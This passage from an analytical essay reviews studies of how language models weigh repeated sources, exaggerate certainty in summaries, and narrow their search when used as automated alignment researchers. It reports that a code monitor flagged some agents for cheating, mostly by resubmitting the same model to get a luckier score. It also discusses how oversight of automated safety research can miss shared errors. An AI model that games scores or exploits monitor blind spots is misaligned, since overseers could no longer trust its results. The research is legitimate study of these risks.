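Many sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Two teams may test the method on the same benchmark, for example, and a flaw in the benchmark would mislead both. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for such cases. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors with equal variance, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the sources are worth

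$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For five sources that all report the result in the example, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 79% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of sources would be worth only two independent ones, which would justify 90 percent confidence.

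### Which of two web pages persuades a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) was an early test of how language models handle conflicting sources. The researchers had GPT-4 write contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages on both sides. They then gave each model one passage that said yes and one that said no, in both orders, and it had to answer from those passages alone. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

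Every model except GPT-4 was more likely to give the answer a passage supported when the passage's embedding was closer to the question. When the researchers edited the passages, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made a passage less persuasive. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made a passage substantially more persuasive, although its evidence was the same.

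Retrieval also favours text that resembles the question, so a passage like this could rank higher and then have more influence on the answer.

When Wan and colleagues asked the models directly how convincing a passage was, the ratings had little to do with the win rates. An assistant's account of which sources it trusts may therefore be a poor guide to which ones influenced it.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models included LLaMA-2 Chat and the first Claude Instant. The models also weren't given a passage's web address or date, so they had little information for judging the source.

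### Repetition, majorities and the type of source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on pairs of tables. Each table named its source, and the two tables in a pair disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, place or organisation. Most of the models favoured facts from government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

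The researchers then set one government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |

The models responded much more strongly to a second copy from the same user than to a second user who agreed, even though only the second user could be adding new evidence. The copy was enough to make all of the models prefer social media to the government agency.

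When two unattributed tables disagreed, nothing in the prompt could settle which was right. Even so, nine of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" a probability of 20 percent or less.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested repetition with news reports. Copying is common in news: their software linked 18.9 percent of 200,000 articles to a near-copy from another outlet. In the main experiment, four models judged 80 false claims about invented people. The table shows how many they accepted as true:

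| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

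The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had no other knowledge to rely on. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how gullible they are in general. Copies greatly increased acceptance by the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, though both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to sway with copies, and its rise from 64 to 76 percent could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. This matters for research assistants because a preprint, a company announcement and a newsletter usually describe the same experiment in different words.

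### How sure the assistant says it is

An assistant's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 75 percent of the answers it gives with 75 percent confidence are right. The usual measure, which *NOVA* (2026) applies to systems that retrieve text, is the expected calibration error. It sorts *N* answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

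$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If the assistant in the opening example reports 99.6 percent confidence in its answer whenever it finds five copies of such an experiment, but is right 75 percent of the time, it is overconfident in those answers by 24.6 percentage points.

Contrary evidence should lower a model's confidence, but *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found only a slight drop in the models tested. The drop wasn't statistically significant, except when GPT-4o stated its confidence in words.

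Retrieval can also make confidence much more accurate. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether models could assign the right level of confidence to scientific claims. Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 percent, while longer reasoning did not help. Some of the gain could have come from pages where experts had already stated their confidence. A new claim about sycophancy has no such page, so the assistant would have to weigh the experiments itself.

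### Summaries that claim more than the paper

An assistant can also become too confident about a single paper by dropping its qualifications. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a text's conclusion as broad if the text described its results in the present tense, presented them as true of a whole category of people or things, or used them to support a recommendation.

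One trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
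|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Three of the four models tested did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts, although Claude 3.7's rate of broad conclusions was twice that of the abstracts. They also compared three models with medical experts who had summarised the same articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

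Their measure is strict. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader conclusion, and many readers wouldn't notice the difference.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and measured certainty instead of scope. Another model judged which of two texts sounded more certain, and its judgments of single sentences matched the average human judgment better than a typical person's did. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50 percent of them sound more certain and 20 percent less certain, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 32 percent sound more certain and 24 percent less. Exaggeration isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.4 made 15 percent sound more certain and 31 percent less.

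Another test by the same researchers is closer to a research assistant's work. Five smaller models summarised 500 abstracts as if for a literature review. The summaries changed the certainty of between 15 and 25 percent of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are less certain because the researchers haven't yet compared the automatic judge's assessments with people's on whole documents.

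An instruction to preserve certainty helped only partly. Increases in certainty became about as rare as decreases, but around 40 percent of the rewritten findings still changed. The two studies had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero reduced broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but increased changes in certainty in Belem and colleagues', so this setting isn't a reliable way to get faithful summaries.

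Papers may also be worded more confidently than they used to be. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent less common in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use.

Models may also read too much into broad claims. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought such claims applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. If one model drops a qualification from a summary, another model reading it could take the claim to be broader than intended. But the published version of the paper reports that DeepSeek often justified its high ratings by citing other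 research, so they may sometimes be right.

### What a reader loses when disagreement disappears

All six models that Liu and colleagues tested wrote fewer critical citations than human authors did. Five of them also wrote more supporting citations. For GPT-5.1, 41 percent of citations were supporting, compared with 21 percent for human authors. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote fewer of both kinds, which made its citations more neutral.

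The models kept contrasting citations as contrasts only 35 to 51 percent of the time. The works they chose to disagree with were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose, which were mostly recent and less famous. A reader could therefore see some disagreement in a review and still miss the current dispute.

Missing contrary results directly affect an assistant's confidence. Suppose a method starts with even odds of working, three independent experiments each triple those odds, and two others each divide them by three. Together, the five experiments leave the odds at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Without the two contrary experiments, the odds would be 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. A careful reader of a literature review might notice that several posts describe the same experiment, but nothing in the review would show that two experiments are missing.

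When a review leaves out conflicting results, the reader also loses the reasons for the disagreement. If a remedy for sycophancy works in short conversations but fails in long ones, the conflicting results show where it is safe to use. A team that reads only that the remedy "reduces sycophancy" might spend months applying it to long conversations.

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that literature tools should report how much information a summary removed and whether the reader can recover it. For a disputed claim, a tool could do much of this by listing the contrary experiments with links.

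### Whether the results apply to alignment

None of these experiments used alignment questions. Wan and colleagues used public controversies. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, as did Metales and colleagues. The tests of summaries covered medicine and general science. Liu and colleagues' papers on language processing come closest, since many alignment papers appear at similar conferences.

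Assistants seem likely to make the same mistakes with alignment research, though the mistakes could be larger or smaller. Forum posts often link to the paper they discuss, which makes repetition easier to trace than in news. But if few people replicate alignment experiments, as Navaie's small pilot suggests, more of the apparent agreement between sources will be repetition.

### When repetition is evidence

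Repetition is evidence when the person repeating a claim has added something. If five teams ran the opening experiment independently and got the same result, that would justify 99.6 percent confidence. A post by someone who reran the original code is weaker evidence than a new experiment, but it makes a bug less likely.

Always treating a group of related sources as one source is also a mistake. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* points out that each noisy report from a shared source can contain some new information. In the example with five sources and a correlation of 0.5, treating them as one gives 75 percent confidence, but the correct figure is 86 percent.

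Three copies of a report should count as much as the report alone, but a note saying that the copies are a single source can make an assistant trust them less. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an extreme case. It accepted 64 percent of false claims from one report, but none from three copies with the note. It also rejected the true claims about invented people. It treated the note as a warning instead of a correction to the number of sources.

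### What reduces double counting

Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79 percent. The training also aimed to preserve the model's existing preferences among sources, which may not suit alignment research, where a forum post by the person who ran an experiment may describe it better than a newspaper does.

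Source labels are useful only if they are accurate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim. In Metales and colleagues' test, however, a false note saying that copies were independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance.

Removing copies before the model reads them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the model only the earliest report from each group of copies. This reduced the share of false claims phi4 accepted to 9 percent, from 57 to 67 percent, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

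To catch reworded copies, the researchers flagged a report if less than 40 percent of its names, dates and numbers were missing from an earlier report. This test caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17 percent of articles that journalists had written from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

Forum posts about a paper are probably more like those articles than like automatic rewrites. The test could also make the opposite error, since independent experiments on sycophancy may name the same models and benchmarks.

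A better research method would be to trace each claim to its original experiment. The assistant would record who ran the experiment, on which models and with what data, then group the documents that describe the same experiment. Current models may be good enough at recording these details. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts at structured extraction and appraisal of biomedical papers, though it lists spotting contradictions among the tasks that still need work.

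A second model might miss the same errors in the groups, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer. Having a person open the papers behind the two or three experiments that most affect the answer would be safer.

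## What automated alignment researchers choose to try

Some AI systems now run experiments as well as read about them. This should correct some of the errors that come from reading alone, because a remedy for sycophancy that only sounds good will score poorly when tested. But a system can test only the remedies it thinks of, and many of its ideas come from the literature.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a system of automated alignment researchers. For each of ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open-weight model. For sycophancy, the model was Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

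### How the system works

1. Four "librarian" agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, search the web and write a shared survey of earlier methods. One covers safety training in general, one covers the failure itself, one covers its causes and how to measure it, and one covers recent related work.
2. Each of the five research agents reads the survey and the team's leaderboard, searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods.
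3. The agent writes up its first choice as a short paper with at least five references, before it has any results.
4. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checks the code. It rejects methods that use test data or learn from a stronger model's answers.
5. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the result, which goes on a forum that the whole team can read.
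6. The agent starts again with a new proposal, and the team continues for up to 48 hours.

Each survey entry gives a method's main idea, when it should and shouldn't help, its training objective, and the settings needed to reproduce it. The research agents can add entries as they work. The format suits experimental papers with clear instructions. A forum post that argues for a new way of thinking about sycophancy but proposes no training method would be hard to turn into an entry.

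The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. On each benchmark it is

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The team's overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve one of them gets zero.

Chen and colleagues report that the team proposed 221 methods for reducing sycophancy, and that the best closed 26 percent of the gap. That method closed 68 percent on a test of feedback and 33 percent on a benchmark called ELEPHANT. Together with the overall result, these scores imply that it closed only about 8 percent on the third test, which covers factual answers. For the other nine failures, the best methods closed between 39 and 96 percent of the gap.

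For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For the seven failures where Chen and colleagues collected ideas from human researchers, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

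### One method for each failure

Chen and colleagues found that agents working on a given failure converged on one training method, "driven by the dominant literature". For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods followed an approach that Wei and colleagues published in 2023 and trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

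The favoured method differed from one failure to another, so the agents weren't simply applying the same technique to everything. This fits the explanation that they followed the literature on each failure, but three other things could have contributed:

- The rules ruled out some alternatives. Agents couldn't use a stronger model's answers, which left the small model's own answers as an obvious source of training data. The 30-minute limit made reinforcement learning impractical.
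- The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code, so an early success could attract the whole team.
- The popular method may simply be a good one.

Chen and colleagues didn't separate these causes. They removed the survey in one run, but reported how this affected the score, not the agents' choice of methods. A better test would give several teams surveys that emphasise different remedies for sycophancy, then compare what each team proposes.

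People who know the same literature can converge on similar ideas too. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without it. Their write-ups also cite two of the same papers.

### What the 98 percent leaves out

The figure understates the breadth of the search on sycophancy. It describes where the training answers came from, but the agents could still choose how to train on them and what to add. In the main sycophancy run, 74 percent of methods also used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

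These choices had a large effect on the results. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with tighter rules:

| What the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training the model to match the probabilities that a copy of itself gives to each word. The winning method used steering to make that copy less sycophantic, then trained the model to imitate it. Each row shows the result of a single search, so the difference between 4.5 and 6.0 percent could easily be chance, but the other gaps are much larger.

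An assistant that reported only "98 percent used the same approach" would leave out the choices that seem to have mattered most. But all this variety is within one broad kind of remedy, training a model on its own answers. It doesn't include, for example, redesigning the chatbot to ask for evidence before it responds to a user's opinion.

### How they measured diversity

Chen and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 read the literature on each failure and divide the known remedies into seven to ten families. They assigned every proposed method to a family, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in a moving window of 41 methods. To compare failures with different numbers of families, they divided the entropy by its maximum:

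$$\text{evenness}=\frac{-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i}{\log_2 K}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of methods in family *i*, and *K* is the number of families. Evenness is 0 if all the methods belong to one family and 1 if they are divided equally among the families.

Average evenness stayed near 0.5 and fell slightly over the run. With eight families, 0.5 means an entropy of 1.5 bits, equivalent to using about 2.8 (2<sup>1.5</sup>) families equally. This is hardly a monoculture, the word Chen and colleagues use for their counts of training methods. The two measures disagree because they use different categories for the same proposals.

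The families of remedies came from the literature, so the measure can't easily detect a new kind of remedy. The model doing the sorting would probably put it in the nearest existing family. The measure also can't show whether the literature has neglected a whole class of remedies, because a class that nobody has published on has no family.

### Whether convergence did any harm

Agents that start with the most popular method can still find a better one if they respond to the scores. When working on two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they began mostly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once it had scored better. This is good evidence that the literature didn't keep them from changing methods, at least when the alternative was also well known.

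Chen and colleagues also report that diversity didn't track performance, because evenness stayed roughly flat while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence because the best score so far can never fall, so it would rise or stay level whatever happened to diversity. The average team also reached about 80 percent of its final score in the first quarter of the run, and Chen and colleagues call this exploratory phase the productive part. But early gains are usually easier, so the timing doesn't prove that exploration caused them.

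Comparing the ten failures doesn't show whether diversity helps, either. The teams working on privacy violations, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end, and their best methods closed 57, 40 and 96 percent of the gap. The other seven teams' best methods closed between 26 and 82 percent. Some failures are harder to fix than others, which could easily hide any effect of diversity.

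A literature survey seems to have helped the agents, but the evidence is weak. In two sycophancy runs without internet access, the team given a survey written beforehand closed 29.4 percent of the gap after 150 methods, while the team without one closed 20.7 percent. A team with both the survey and internet access closed only 23.3 percent, though it seems unlikely that internet access made the agents worse. Each figure comes from one run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than these differences.

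The literature still had some influence on the team without a survey, since Opus 4.8 had presumably learned about many of the same methods in training.

### Requiring novel methods

Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents away from familiar ideas. They reran the searches on sycophancy and power seeking, but allowed a method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. Sonnet 5 had to search for earlier work, then judge whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have come up with the method. An agent could revise a rejected proposal any number of times.

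The requirement made the agents' winning methods more novel, according to AI judges. The winner's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Experienced researchers' ideas averaged 36 and 41 respectively, so the judges rated them no more novel than the methods that won without the requirement.

The effects on performance were mixed:

| Failure | Benchmark score | Behaviour in conversation |
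|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Better than the ordinary search | Worse, and only slightly better than no training |
| Power seeking | About the same | Much safer |

The last column comes from Petri, an auditing tool in which one model talks to another to provoke bad behaviour. From the benchmarks alone, Chen and colleagues would have concluded that novelty helped with sycophancy and made no difference to power seeking, but the audits suggest nearly the opposite. With one search for each failure, neither result is strong evidence about novelty in general, but the power-seeking result does show that the ordinary search missed a much better method.

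### Different starting points

An earlier Anthropic study found a clearer benefit from diversity. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

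$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model trained by weak model}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers}-\text{weak model}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The team of agents reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours when each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data.

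Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed much more slowly than agents given directions, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Wen and colleagues don't attribute the agents' narrow choice of ideas to the research literature.

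The August study seems to contradict this. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human researcher's idea to start from, and these performed about as well as 30 runs without one. They also compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose agents each had a different idea. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

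The five different ideas widened the search at first. Entropy started at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally used families, compared with 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families, for teams with a shared idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended up near 0.4 bits. A window of eleven methods has an entropy of 0.44 bits if ten belong to one family and one to another.

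The results may have differed because the April directions were vague, while the August ideas were complete proposals that the agents had to implement before trying anything else. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found that a list of specific ideas written in advance led to much worse results than vague directions. The choice of problem may also have mattered. Jailbreaks already have several published remedies, so agents without guidance had good places to start, whereas the published methods for weak-to-strong training performed poorly.

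Chance may also explain some of the gap, because Wen and colleagues ran one team with directions and one without. The August comparison is stronger evidence, although its test of five different ideas covered only jailbreaks.

Wen and colleagues ask whether agents need research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, or "just diversity". An agent can try many bad ideas if each test takes little time and compute, as with a small model that trains in 30 minutes. A team that wants to know whether a remedy for sycophancy still works after a year of conversations with the same user can test very few ideas, so it has to choose them well.

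### Whether models can judge research proposals

When experiments are expensive, an assistant has to judge proposals before anyone tests them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the recorded preference 60 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for other researchers.

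With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Differences between models are even weaker evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the oldest models in the test, scored 62 percent when asked for its own opinion instead of a prediction. The human figure is also uncertain. Without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62 percent and people scored about 70.

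The proposals and the preferences came from a small part of the field:

- **The original proposals.** The study started from 93 proposals by full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) and the UK's AI Security Institute. They covered three areas of experimental safety research.
- **The proposals in the test.** Opus 4.6 turned these into questions and wrote 135 new proposals in response. An AI agent helped choose which to keep, using similarity to the original 93 as a sign of quality. Baig and colleagues say that this improved the proposals but made them less novel.
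- **The raters.** Ten researchers came from MATS, a training fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. Their instructions were to judge as mentors in Anthropic's fellowship programme would. A top score meant the sort of idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.
- **The final labels.** Baig and colleagues kept only strong preferences that raters held with high confidence. One rater set 38 of the 92 labels, and two set 65 between them.

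*TASTE* is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model could help select projects for that fellowship, but a much weaker test of whether it can recognise good safety research of any kind. For example, the raters might value a psychologist's proposal to study how people learn to discount flattery from a chatbot, but nothing ensures that the test includes a proposal like it. A model could score 100 percent and still overlook the same kinds of research that a few institutions overlook. This is a particular concern because a few companies already receive many of the citations in safety research.

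Baig and colleagues found that some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Baig and colleagues don't blame the literature for the models' errors.

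The study didn't test whether the literature contributed, because it didn't vary what the models had read. But one analysis suggests that the models' knowledge of the literature wasn't the main problem. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal was more novel relative to forums, laboratory blogs and arXiv papers, the answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. The models could apparently recognise novelty but gave it little weight when choosing.

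This could matter when someone asks an assistant to rank research on sycophancy. The assistant might correctly identify an unusual proposal as new and still rank it below a familiar one. Asking for separate ratings of novelty, importance and feasibility would at least let the user see when this happens.

The human preferences were also unstable. Before discussing the proposals in pairs, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Of 129 disagreements, 17 percent arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9 percent because someone didn't know about earlier work. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the models couldn't search the web and that the raters had only about ten minutes for each proposal. The schedule supports the ten-minute estimate, since it allowed 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals.

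### Taste learned from citations

Other researchers have used citations to measure good taste, which avoids needing raters but makes the assistant depend directly on what people already cite. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, and the team suspects that citation speed is a flawed measure anyway.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to make a similar prediction. They define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it is expected to ever receive. Their training data contained 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers, each matched by field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. The models were given only titles, abstracts and dates.

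Tong and colleagues' best model chose the more cited of two papers 82.7 percent of the time, up from 69.7 percent before training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper in both presentation orders, so independent guesses would have scored 25 percent. Accuracy was about as high for papers published after the training period. Training also improved accuracy on pairs of papers linked to the same academic and pairs on similar topics, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise famous authors or popular subjects.

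These are strong results for predicting citations, but the definition treats a citation as a sign of value whatever the reason for it. In the muscle-disease dispute, researchers cited papers that supported the beta-amyloid claim far more often than papers that contradicted it. Training on pairs of these papers would reward a model for preferring the supporting ones.

Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose research. The second model earned a reward when the judge preferred one of its ideas to the others it had generated. Three other language models then preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's about 80 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so this result doesn't show whether they would work.

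An assistant trained this way could reinforce the Matthew effect. If papers on new sycophancy benchmarks attract more citations than careful replications do, it would learn to propose more benchmarks. Researchers who followed its advice would then write more of the kind of paper from which it learned this preference. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are imperfect and that some important papers attract few at first.

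*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven measures into an "Academic Taste Index", using publication data from sources such as OpenAlex. It covers six disciplines but not computer science, so it provides little evidence about alignment research. Adding more measures based on publication records wouldn't make up for papers missing from those records. Anthropic's papers, for example, were missing from OpenAlex when Strauss and colleagues used it.

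### Taste measured by experimental results

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured research taste by the results of actual experiments. They gave models eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results. Another AI agent, the same for every model, wrote the code, which separated research judgment from programming skill.

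The main measure compares how much computing time a model and a human expert need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{expert's computing time}}{\text{model's computing time}}$$

The multiplier is the time an expert needs divided by the time a model needs, so if an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

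This is much better than the results on *TASTE* would suggest, but *TasteVal* measures how well a model designs the next experiment on a given problem, while *TASTE* measures how well it chooses which problem deserves attention. *TasteVal* also gives quick feedback, so a model can change course when an idea fails. In *TASTE* the model has to commit to a choice based on a short description.

*TasteVal* is also good evidence that the best models can do more than repeat published methods. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the problems from scratch and checked that unmodified solutions to similar problems wouldn't score well. They didn't measure how varied the experiments were, so Opus 5.5 may have succeeded by exploring widely or by refining one good idea.

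An experiment on sycophancy could give a model and several experts the same chatbot to improve. It would show which of them could reduce sycophancy with the least compute, but not whether sycophancy was the right problem to work on or whether the benchmark measured the kind of sycophancy that harms users.

### Errors that nobody notices

Experiments only correct errors that affect the score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their argument has four steps:

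1. Before releasing a powerful system, people need an overall judgment of whether it is safe. They can't simply release it and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect tests.
2. Deciding what those tests show, and how to combine them, has no clear right answer, and human judgment about it is often systematically wrong.
3. Agents trained to win human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. The mistakes that remain will be mostly the ones reviewers miss.
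4. In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. In alignment, a developer might release a dangerous system before that happens.

Combining evidence is especially difficult because agents share weights, training data and methods. Suppose three agents each test whether a chatbot has a serious sycophancy problem, and each test has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, all three miss the problem 0.1 percent of the time. But suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that all three share a flaw, such as using only short conversations when the problem appears in long ones. The chance that all three miss it is then

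$$0.05+0.95\times0.1^3\approx 5.1\%$$

or about 50 times as high. Each test could be carefully done and accurately reported, and the conclusion would still be far too confident. Using agents from different companies might not help much, since models from different companies also tend to choose the same papers to cite.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to automate work that has objective benchmarks, which measure whether a method works with a score rather than a person's opinion. This is a fair reply for some errors. If an agent wrongly believes that a remedy reduces sycophancy on a benchmark, the evaluator will show that it doesn't.

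But Chen and colleagues' own sycophancy results show how much still depends on the choice of test. The most novel method did better than the ordinary one on the benchmarks but worse in the audit, so they would have missed the problem if they had run only the benchmarks. The auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the audit could still have missed a weakness shared by Claude models.

They also chose failures that researchers had already studied widely, and they acknowledge that agents need a benchmark to improve against. The literature therefore influenced the choice of problems before the agents proposed anything. For example, an agent in this system won't work on sycophancy towards groups of users if nobody has published a good test for it.

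Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect undetected errors but don't measure how common they are. Human research also contains undetected errors, as the myositis literature shows. Their claim that automation makes the problem worse is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by planting similar errors in human-written and AI-written research on sycophancy and seeing which ones reviewers catch. This would cover errors that people know how to plant, but perhaps not the unfamiliar kinds that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

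Narrow searches are harder to detect than cheating. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. An agent that tries only familiar methods breaks no rule, and each of its results may be correct.

Bowkis and colleagues' list of hard-to-supervise tasks includes judging whether a body of research is broad enough and deciding how to divide resources between directions. In the sycophancy search, the scores show which versions of the popular approach worked best, but provide almost no information about approaches the agents never tried. Testing those approaches would mean using some of the computing budget on ideas that look less promising, and the scores can't show in advance how much to use.

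## How to audit a research assistant for narrowing

Epistemic narrowing occurs when an assistant's output covers fewer sources, claims or approaches than the relevant literature supports. Nobody appears to have published an audit that tests an alignment assistant for this, but researchers have audited commercial AI search tools, and an auditor could adapt their methods.

### Audits of AI search tools

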